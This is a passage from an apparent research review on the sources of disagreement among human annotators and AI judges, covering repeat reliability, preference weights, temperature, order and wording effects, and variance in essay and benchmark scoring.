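The length of the delay between ratings affects what a repeat rating measures. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were one step on the scale. After looking at the changed ratings, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, which is a change in judgment policy rather than a lapse. They also concluded that the images weren't ambiguous.

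Most preference datasets can't support even the simpler comparison between people. Besides MultiPref and MT-Bench, Jha looked at two well-known collections, PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the raters.

Without repeated judgments from the same annotators, an agreement rate of 67% could mean that annotators share every preference but slip 21% of the time, or that they never slip but have different preferences.

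### What annotators reward

Annotators' explanations of their choices aren't dependable, so asking for them is a poor substitute for estimating the annotators' weights, even though it would be easier. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, Wu secretly put the rejected response on that page and presented it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

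In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and the participant chose an answer that explained the link to Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. The participant might still have made the same choice on a second try, though. The explanation page displayed only one response, so failing to notice the swap shows poor memory of the choice more than an unstable preference.

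Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, estimated people's preferences from their choices in seven datasets. To find cues without choosing them in advance, they trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the differences between paired responses. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then read pairs in which a feature was prominent and described what they had in common.

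Next, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each feature was related to the choice, holding the difference in word count constant. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in how often a response won. LMArena began as Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
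| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of abstract advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
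| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Preferences about confidence and tone conflict between datasets. Reddit users rewarded definitive answers and liked slang, while PRISM participants penalized definitive opinions and preferred a formal tone. The datasets conflict more over refusals. HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, but LMArena users penalized refusals more than any other feature.

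These conflicts may come from differences in the material rather than in the people's policies. PRISM participants were talking about values, often on subjects such as abortion, where a neutral tone may seem more appropriate than in a Reddit thread about cooking. The same person could reasonably reward slang in one setting and penalize it in the other. Similarly, the requests that models refused on LMArena may have been more innocent than those in HH-RLHF. Separating the effects of the people and the material would require both groups to judge the same pairs.

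The estimates are also imperfect measures of the weights in a judgment policy. Each regression controls for length but not for the other 31 features, so if well-formatted answers tend to be more thorough, the estimate for formatting will include some of the effect of thoroughness. Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause the choices.

Some evidence suggests that people do respond to these features. In the Community Alignment dataset, 60.4% of the explanations annotators gave for their choices matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Explanations are therefore informative on average, though any single one could be made up.

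Together, the features predicted choices moderately well, averaging 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.77, so people's choices contain regularities that the features miss. The reward model's remaining errors may reflect inconsistency or stable differences between people, since the model used one set of preferences for everyone.

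Community Alignment offers more direct evidence of differences between people. For this dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries talked to a model about their values and then chose between its answers. Movva and colleagues used only a few of each person's choices to estimate separate weights for individual annotators, and these predicted the person's other choices better than shared weights did. Lapses of attention could hardly produce this result, because a random slip on one pair doesn't help predict the next choice.

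People can also agree on what a response is like but disagree on whether it is better. Cao and colleagues saw this pattern in AI judges, then found it among seven people who rated 23 specially selected pairs.

None of these regressions shows how much weight people give to correctness. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively right answers, because correctness might dominate people's choices on those questions and their method was unlikely to detect it.

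### When more than one verdict is reasonable

An annotator may think either of two verdicts would be fair but have to give just one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It is different from thinking two responses are equally good. If a question is ambiguous, for example, one response may be clearly better on one reading and clearly worse on the other.

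An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model with three stages. A careful annotator would consistently accept a certain set of verdicts as reasonable. A lapse of attention may change that set. The annotator then picks one verdict from whatever set remains. For each item, the model is

$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of annotators who would accept each set of verdicts if they were careful, $E$ gives the probability of each lapse, and $F$ gives the probability of picking each verdict from each set. $O$ gives the observed share of annotators who gave each verdict.

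Suppose 100 people must say whether an answer is helpful. Twenty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 50 think either is reasonable. If one in five of those 50 picks "yes", then "yes" gets 30 votes and "no" gets 70, even though 70 people consider "yes" reasonable. A group in which 30 people accept only "yes" and 70 accept only "no" would produce the same count. If five of the people who accept only "no" in the first group misread the answer and vote "yes", then "yes" gets 35 votes, and again nobody could tell why from the votes alone.

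Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot recover the set of verdicts each person considers reasonable when there are more possible sets than answer options, even if nobody lapses. Asking people to mark every such verdict solves this problem, as does adding a "maybe" option for those who accept both "yes" and "no".

Indeterminacy also affects how to interpret repeated verdicts. If Ana thinks both verdicts are reasonable and picks one at random each time, she will look inconsistent. If Ben thinks the same but always says "no" when in doubt, he will seem to have a stricter standard than someone who says "yes" when in doubt. Neither has had a lapse, and they agree on which verdicts are reasonable. Indeterminacy could account for some of the low repeat rate for "slightly better" verdicts.

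The researchers used simulations to compare how lapses and forced choices affect the selection of the AI judge that best reproduces human decisions. Even when annotators lapsed 30% of the time, the lapses usually affected the selection less than how people and AI judges picked from several reasonable verdicts. Lapses lower every AI judge's measured agreement with humans, so they often leave the judges' ranking unchanged. Forced choices can do more harm because people and AI judges may lean in opposite directions when in doubt.

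This result doesn't show that lapses are rare or harmless in human data. The researchers set the lapse rate, gave all annotators the same rate and assumed that AI judges never lapse. Lapses also considerably distorted estimates of how common a property such as toxicity was, especially when people tended to err in one direction. In the simulations, a decision based on a single rating differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than correcting for forced choices did.

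In tests on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method could select an AI judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an example from the earlier version, the best judge depended on what annotators would have accepted. The dataset of online comments combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into a single category, so the researchers had to assume what share of the annotators who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at reproducing human decisions about which comments to block. At 30%, another model was better.

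### Factual tasks and matters of taste

An annotator's weights can be wrong only relative to some standard. Community Alignment asked annotators for their "genuine opinions", so someone who dislikes advice about sustainability is not making an error. But if the task is to choose the more accurate answer, an annotator who rewards bold headings is using the wrong weights, even if they sincerely like headings. Votes against refusals on LMArena are harder to classify, because they may accurately reflect users' dissatisfaction yet still be a poor guide for a developer who wants a safe model.

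Agreement is higher on tasks that leave less room for taste. In *HREF*, annotators agreed on 74.3% of pairs for reasoning about numerical data, 73.8% for extracting information and 71.9% for questions about a supplied text, but only 62.6% for brainstorming and 59.5% for open questions. The differences are fairly small, and annotators still disagreed on about a quarter of the numerical pairs. In some of those pairs, both answers may have been right, leaving annotators to choose on style and clarity. In others, an annotator may have missed an error or noticed it only some of the time.

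For factual tasks, the evidence doesn't show which error dominates. Repeat tests of preferences haven't separated factual questions from others, and Movva and colleagues left such questions out of their regressions. The best available guide is the older studies of experts, in which wrong weights reduced accuracy more than inconsistency did. When people grade text, some apparent wrong weights are probably failures to notice errors, as when Wu's participant called a false statement accurate. Those failures could be just as persistent as wrong weights, so it would be risky to assume that annotators' factual mistakes are mostly random.

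For matters of taste, which error dominates depends on how close the two responses are. Personal weights predict people's choices better than shared weights do, so some differences between people are stable, and those differences are legitimate when the task asks for an opinion. On close pairs, inconsistency probably causes more of the disagreement than stable differences do. Participants who had called an answer "slightly better" chose it again only 58.6% of the time three days later, so a single such verdict is weak evidence even of that person's own preference.

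## How much of AI judges' disagreement is inconsistency?

Inconsistency can cause more than half of the disagreement between two AI judges when the responses are closely matched. It causes less of their disagreement on ordinary material, and almost none of the difference between their average scores on a large benchmark. Estimates vary this widely partly because some studies count single verdicts, while others compare rankings or averages over thousands of items.

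### Running the same judge again

Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs, with 50 trials per pair. The models departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every trial on 11 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. On eight pairs, each model departed from its majority verdict more than 20% of the time. Most of the unstable pairs involved coding, writing or reasoning.

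Yagubyan also reports that the two judges agreed on 76% of the pairs. Dividing the 13.6% by the remaining 24% would not give the share of disagreement due to inconsistency. The 76% comes from comparing each judge's majority verdict over 50 trials, which cancels out most random variation. The 13.6% is the rate at which a single verdict departs from its judge's majority. Two runs of the same judge disagree more often than that, because either one can depart from the majority.

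Yagubyan lists the results for each pair, which allow a fairer comparison. If a judge's minority verdicts on a pair all went to one alternative, two runs of the same judge would disagree about 18% of the time, and single runs of different judges would disagree roughly 30% of the time. By the same subtraction as for human annotators, inconsistency accounts for about 60% of the disagreement between judges. Part of the stable remainder arises because GPT-4.1-mini calls ties more often. A tie was its majority verdict on three of the seven pairs where the judges' majority verdicts differed.

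That 60% is probably high for AI judges in general, because Yagubyan used closely matched pairs, a shuffled order and a setting that makes the models' output more random. Under these conditions, a single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching even 90% took 15 trials. These figures show how quickly the majority settles, but not whether it was right, because Yagubyan had no human verdicts on the same pairs.

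*Pinned and Still Unstable* used more ordinary prompts, from the standard benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer to each prompt, in ten runs under nominally identical conditions. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
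| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those comparisons two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar disagreement rates, 34% to 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. Haiku was more consistent overall because its verdict changed on far fewer comparisons.

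Somewhat newer models also repeat most of their verdicts, at least when the question has only two possible answers. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges each question twice, in identical wording. The judges decided whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, which of two responses was better, and how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how often five of the judges repeated their first answer.

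| Judge | True or false | More relevant passage | Coherence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 97.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 96.2% | 67.0% |

How researchers access a model can affect a judge's consistency as much as which model they use. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but only 68.4% when they used an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty and didn't let them control the randomness of the model's output. A judge's repeat reliability in one system may therefore not hold in another.

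### What temperature zero does

A language model writes by choosing one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and a setting called *temperature*, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software draws a token at random using the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token. Researchers often set the temperature of AI judges to zero so that others can reproduce their results.

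Suppose a judge answers with a single token and, at a temperature of 1, picks the first of two responses 55% of the time. Two runs will then disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). At a temperature of 0, the judge will pick the first response every time and appear perfectly consistent, even though its probabilities for the two responses were nearly even. Its accuracy on this pair will rise from 55% to 100% if the first response is better, but fall from 45% to 0% if the second is.

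For a judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, setting the temperature to zero has the same effect as taking a majority vote over many runs. It can make single verdicts more accurate where the judge's usual verdict is right, but it doesn't change the usual verdict or the weights behind it. The comparison is looser for judges that write out their reasoning first. As Messing notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, always taking the likeliest token can commit a long chain of reasoning to an early step that doesn't reflect the range of answers the model would otherwise give.

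Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the rate of departures from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also found variation, although all its judges ran at temperature zero. The paper suggests that small rounding differences may be responsible, because a server processes each request alongside others that arrive at the same time, but it didn't test this. Some models don't allow the setting. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it, so Bellibatlu and colleagues used the provider's default.

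An essay-scoring experiment shows more directly that temperature affects inconsistency but has little effect on stable differences between judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had AI judges score student essays at a temperature of 0.7 and rescore some of them at zero. Lowering the temperature removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, while the judges' averages differed from one another by up to 219 points.

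### Why order and wording effects can look like noise

As the test with edited images showed, shuffling the responses can make a steady judge look inconsistent. For example, an otherwise steady judge might pick whichever response comes first on 20% of pairs. If a researcher shuffles the order before each run, its verdicts will differ between two runs on 10% of pairs. This order effect is part of the judge's judgment policy, because the judge gives a steady weight to position, an irrelevant cue.

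Shuffling is still worthwhile. With a fixed order, the same weight would favour whichever model's answers the researcher always listed first.

Order effects are small in some recent judges and substantial in others. When Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time. GPT-5.4 chose one of the two positions about 58% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about 59%. An even split doesn't prove that order has no effect, because a judge could favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others. (Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response, but also notes that the same model had written all the responses labelled A, so it may have been favouring its own work.)

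The same problem arises when the instructions are reworded. In Yagubyan's study, two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. But each majority came from only 20 trials, so if a judge was almost evenly split on a pair, running the original prompt another 20 times could also have produced a different majority.

Bellibatlu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each judge about each item four times, twice in one wording and twice in another. They asked, for example, whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". They subtracted each judge's agreement between different wordings from its agreement when the wording stayed the same. On average, rewording lowered agreement by an additional 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preferences and 3.4 for relevance. These averages exclude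 judges that repeated fewer than 90% of their verdicts on a task, because a judge that already contradicts itself often has less agreement left to lose.

Rerunning a judge at temperature zero isn't enough to reveal its inconsistency. Llama 3 8B repeated all 250 of its coherence ratings when the question was identical but changed a third of them when the wording changed. Many of these changes were probably small, since most changes in coherence ratings across judges were by one point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the average loss of consistency from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4.

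The effects for preferences and relevance are less certain. The 25 judges come from only eight developers, and models from the same developer may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could be confident that rewording caused a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy.

Random changes to the responses can also shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, took 3,822 responses to questions that might invoke a stereotype, such as which of two employees "lacked the stamina". Four judges decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people or to neither. Random typos in about 30% of the words changed 1.7% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 10.7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, the least robust judge. Across typos and other kinds of careless writing, verdicts changed from "neither"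 to one of the people much more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often. Because these errors mostly go in one direction, averaging over many responses would not cancel them.

### Three kinds of disagreement about one set of essays

Sunkavalli measured judges' differences in level and ranking, as well as their inconsistency, in the same data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English.

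The judges' average scores differed greatly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. A team that chose a judge by its correlation with human scores would hardly notice this gap, because the two correlations were 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The extremes among eleven judges naturally lie further apart than two people do, but even by a measure that allows for this, the AI judges' averages were 8 to 15 times as spread out as the human raters'.

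For the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli used generalizability theory to split the variance of all the scores:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and essay topic | 60.2% |
| Judge (level difference) | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay (different rankings) | 14.3% |
| Repeat (inconsistency) | 7.8% |

The last four rows are the sources of disagreement. We can use three of them, leaving out the small judge × topic component, to calculate how much each contributes to different comparisons between judges:

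| What the judges disagree about | Level difference | Different rankings | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of one essay | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| How much better one essay is than another | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| The average score of 100 essays | 99% | 1% | 0.5% |

Differences in harshness cancel in the second row because a harsh judge marks both essays down. In the third row, inconsistency and stable differences in how judges rank particular essays largely average out over 100 essays, but a judge's harshness affects every score. Inconsistency therefore matters most when judges decide which of two essays is better, and even there it matters less than the stable differences in ranking. Its share would be even smaller at temperature zero.

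Correlations lead to a similar conclusion. The components imply a correlation of 0.72 between two typical judges' scores and a repeat reliability of 0.91 for each judge. Correcting for inconsistency raises the correlation between judges to 0.80, whereas removing their stable differences in ranking would raise it to 0.91.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found an even larger stable share. When one of its three judges scored the same response ten times, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality measured. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221. The variance between judges was therefore roughly 5 to 17 times as large. The paper reports two to four times as much variance, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. Part of the gap arises because some judges give higher scores on average. On faithfulness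 to the source, for instance, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823.

Differences in judges' average scores matter more in some tasks than in others. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested judges in several languages and with several styles of instruction. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in scores for summaries, 25% for answers to questions, 22% for mathematics and under 1% for translations. The same style of instruction could also make one judge harsher and another more lenient. For mathematics, this interaction between judge and style accounted for 30% of the variance, more than the differences between judges' averages.

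How harshly an AI judge scores is stable only while its instructions and model stay the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, which judge was harsher changed in about 6% of pairs for the Portuguese essays and 22% for the English ones. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same Brazilian essays by 133 points on average. A school that switched versions between two years could mistake the drop for a steep decline in its students' writing.

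### Stable scores and accurate scores

Having the same AI judge score an output more than once makes its scores more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a repeat reliability of at least 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two. Two trained raters had scored every English essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the judges' errors with the differences between those raters. Even with three scores per essay, the best AI judge did better than this human benchmark on only one of four sets of essays.

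Calibration tests show how much of the error comes from judges scoring too high or too low on average. Sunkavalli used up to 100 human-scored Brazilian essays to measure how far each judge's average was from the human average, then subtracted that difference from the judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays and 160 with 100. Squared error, which can be compared with the variances above, fell by about 30% with 100 essays. Correcting for scores that were too spread out or too bunched together as well reduced the typical error to 154 points.

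The remaining error combines the judges' different rankings of the essays, the judges' inconsistency, and any mistakes in the human scores. The Brazilian data include only one set of human scores per essay, so nobody can tell how much of the error comes from mistakes in those scores.

The remaining error still has serious consequences if the scores decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the calibrated judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays.

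A single correction also won't always suit every essay. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher towards strong essays than towards weak ones, so adding the same number of points to every score would leave strong essays scored too low and weak ones too high. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

### What happens in benchmark averages

Inconsistency that affects many individual scores can nearly cancel out in a benchmark average, because lapses push some scores up and others down. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers didn't get the same score in all five runs. But each model's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by at most 0.0017 across the runs, and the gaps between neighbouring models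 were at least 15 times as large.

A panel of stronger judges gave similar results. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems answer questions about office documents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked each answer against a list of claims it should contain, and the majority decided. When the panel graded the same answers three times, the systems' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points. The standard deviation was larger, at 0.25 to 0.45 points, when the systems produced new answers. The judges disagreed more with each other, largely because Gemini was stricter.

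Stable differences between judges don't cancel in this way. Messing shows this with 141 responses from a safety benchmark, almost all harmless. Three judges rated each response as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the instructions, and researchers would normally report the average. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of that average, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently, and 20.8% came from differences between the responses. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%.

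The order of importance changes for a single verdict, such as whether one borderline response is safe, where judges' disagreements about particular responses matter far more than their level differences (differences in overall strictness). Messing's formula averages over 141 responses, which shrinks the disagreements about particular responses but not the level differences. Multiplying 16.7% by 141 undoes this step and makes disagreements about particular responses roughly 54 times as large as level differences.

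Run-to-run variation also depends on the subject. It was smallest for responses that gave specialized advice and largest for those about sex crimes. If we convert Messing's variances into disagreement rates, two runs of one judge would differ on about 0.2% of verdicts in the first category and 6.6% in the second. A benchmark average would hide this difference, but it would matter to a company that uses the judge to block individual messages.

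A judge's overall harshness has little effect on how models rank, because the same judge grades them all, but a preference for certain models' answers can change the ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard ranked only about 1% to 5% of model pairs in opposite orders, while two different judges did so for 7% to 29% of pairs. Some of the disagreement between judges may come from a limit on answer length, which cut off some answers and may have led judges to penalize them differently. On AlpacaEval 2, different judges ranked only 2% to 7% of pairs in opposite orders.

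Inconsistency can still change the order of models whose scores are nearly equal. No rerun in *Pinned and Still Unstable* moved a model from beating the reference to losing to it. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, at least half of the pairs of runs had different sets of models in the top three. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which hardly ever changed a verdict, often changed its top five, because two models were almost tied for fifth.

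More consistent judges would do little to settle these close rankings, because the benchmark has too few prompts. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, five to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on Arena-Hard would still have been too small to be confident about.

### More data and false confidence

Adding more items can make researchers more confident in a figure that depends on one judge. Suppose one judge, with one set of instructions, prefers a certain model in 42% of matches, while the average over many judges and instructions is 39%. A standard 95% confidence interval from 100 matches would extend about 10 points either side of the judge's figure and usually include 39%. With 2,000 matches, the interval would extend only about 2 points either side and usually exclude 39%.

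Messing found this pattern in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena. Three judges scored each match under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average of all 15 combinations as the target. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they included the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for differences between judges and wordings included it at least 95% of the time.

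The target was an average of AI verdicts, so the wider intervals show how much the result might change with another judge or wording, not how far it is from what people prefer. Intervals based only on reruns are narrower still. At temperature zero, a judge that always repeats its verdicts would give an interval of zero width, however much another judge might disagree.

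## What do AI judges weigh, and do they weigh it wrongly?

Each AI judge weighs the qualities of a response consistently, but different judges weigh them differently. Judges also disagree about which response is more correct, so their different weights only partly explain why they choose different winners. Some of their weights are wrong by any sensible standard, such as the weight they give to invented labels saying who wrote a response. For many other qualities, a weight that fits one set of reference verdicts conflicts with another set.

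### How JudgeProfile separates perception from weights

In the JudgeProfile study, Cao and colleagues had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. The judges ranged in size from 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair. It also judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as correctness, detail, warmth and humour, with a separate request for each attribute. These requests did not specify whether having more of an attribute made a response better.

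The judges saw the responses in both orders for every attribute, which brought the total to 182.7 million requests. Cao and colleagues kept a reading only when the judge named the same response both times. They then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's overall verdicts, with that judge's own readings as the cues. A kept reading was coded +1 or −1, depending on which response had more of the attribute, and everything else was coded 0.

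This is closely related to the lens model, but it can't separate every source of disagreement. The judges gave each overall verdict only once, so nobody can calculate their repeat reliability. The readings come from the judges themselves, with no answer key, so they can show that two judges disagree about correctness but not which one is wrong. The readings also don't record the size of a difference. In the temperature question, the long answer's lead on polish would count as 1 whether it was two points or ten.

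### Steady weights that differ between judges

Cao and colleagues report their main results for 19 judges, excluding the two smallest, which chose whichever response came second on about 80% of attribute questions. When they fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets of weights nearly matched, with reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986 across judges. However, the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Estimation error explains little of this disagreement, because fitted weights correlated at 0.944 in a simulation where all the judges had identical true weights.

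The estimates were this steady only when they drew on the whole collection. Within single datasets, which had between about 600 and 4,500 pairs, the correlation between estimates from two halves ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. A team that fits 87 weights to a few thousand of its own verdicts may therefore not get similar weights from a second set of the same size.

On average, the judges' priorities look sensible. If we scale each judge's weights so that their average size is 1, harmfulness has a mean weight of −5.7, correctness of the final answer +4.3, quality of strategy +3.2 and following instructions +2.5. But Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. Mistral Small 24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting.

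A large weight on empathy affects fewer verdicts than its size might suggest, because a weight matters only when the two responses differ on that attribute. The judges reported a clear difference in empathy on about 15% of pairs, compared with 37% for correctness of the final answer.

The judges' policy match, G, is probably higher than 0.609, because many of the 87 attributes overlap. A judge that weights depth and one that weights detail will usually pick the same winner. On average, two of these 19 judges chose the same winner in about 77% of pairs.

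Cao and colleagues tested whether the weights differ only because the judges read the attributes differently. They replaced each judge's readings with the majority's and fitted the weights again. The weights still correlated at only 0.575, and the regressions predicted the judges' verdicts as well as before, at about 82%. But this test can't fully separate misreading from different priorities. If a judge often misreads correctness, its verdicts will follow the majority's reading of correctness only loosely, and the regression will give correctness a small weight even if the judge weighs it heavily. The weights fitted to each judge's own readings avoid this problem, and they differ too.

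### Do judges see the same things?

Judges who chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, not much more than the 85.9% for judges who chose different winners. Even when they chose different winners, all 171 possible pairs of judges agreed more often than chance would predict. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus". It suggests the appealing explanation that judges all identify the same attributes in a response and disagree only about how much weight to give each one.

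The researchers looked for the same pattern in seven people, who judged 23 selected pairs of responses. On the 21 pairs where AI judges had disagreed, two people agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. On the other two pairs, everyone agreed on the better response, but agreement on the attributes was lower, at 84.7%. The researchers had chosen pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes for each. The sample shows that people can agree on attributes while disagreeing on which response is better, but not how often they do.

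For AI judges, the consensus depends heavily on which readings count. The table compares agreement on attributes with agreement on the overall winner.

| Readings included | Agreement on attributes | Agreement on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that survived a change of order | 90.7% | 77.1% |
| The first reading of each attribute | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Those that survived, with "no clear difference" counted as an answer (kappa) | 0.43 | 0.49 |

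The first row favours the attributes because the researchers discarded unsteady attribute readings but could not filter the overall verdicts, which they had collected only once. The advantage disappears without that filter. When judges chose different winners, both had a steady reading on only 22% of the attribute comparisons, so the 85.9% figure describes the clearer differences between responses. Agreement in these cases was 69.5% on the first readings alone.

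Judges also agreed least about the attributes with the largest weights. Cao and colleagues divided the attributes into four groups by weight. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on 87.1% of comparisons in the group with the smallest weights and 76.8% in the group with the largest. The figures below, which include all 21 judges, show how much this varied.

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
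|---|---|---|
| Length | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Quality of strategy | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges agreed about length whether or not they chose the same winner, so misreading length can't explain many of their disagreements. For correctness of the final answer, agreement was 26 points lower when the winners differed. When two judges disagree about which answer is right, at least one has misread the pair. They disagreed in 34% of these comparisons, so at least 17% of the individual readings were wrong, even though the judges had repeated these readings after the order was changed.

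This pattern is consistent with judges choosing the wrong winner because they misjudge correctness. But a judge that favors a response overall may also be more likely to call it correct. Asking each question in a separate request keeps the judge from seeing its earlier verdict, but the same overall preference could still influence both answers. Independent values for correctness would help distinguish these explanations.

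Two further analyses suggest that a judge's readings and weights both matter. Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's verdicts after replacing either its readings or its weights with another judge's. Replacing the readings lowered the share of correct predictions from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing the weights lowered it only to 79.9%. They caution against concluding that readings matter more, because replacing them changes a whole table, while replacing the weights changes only a list of 87 numbers.

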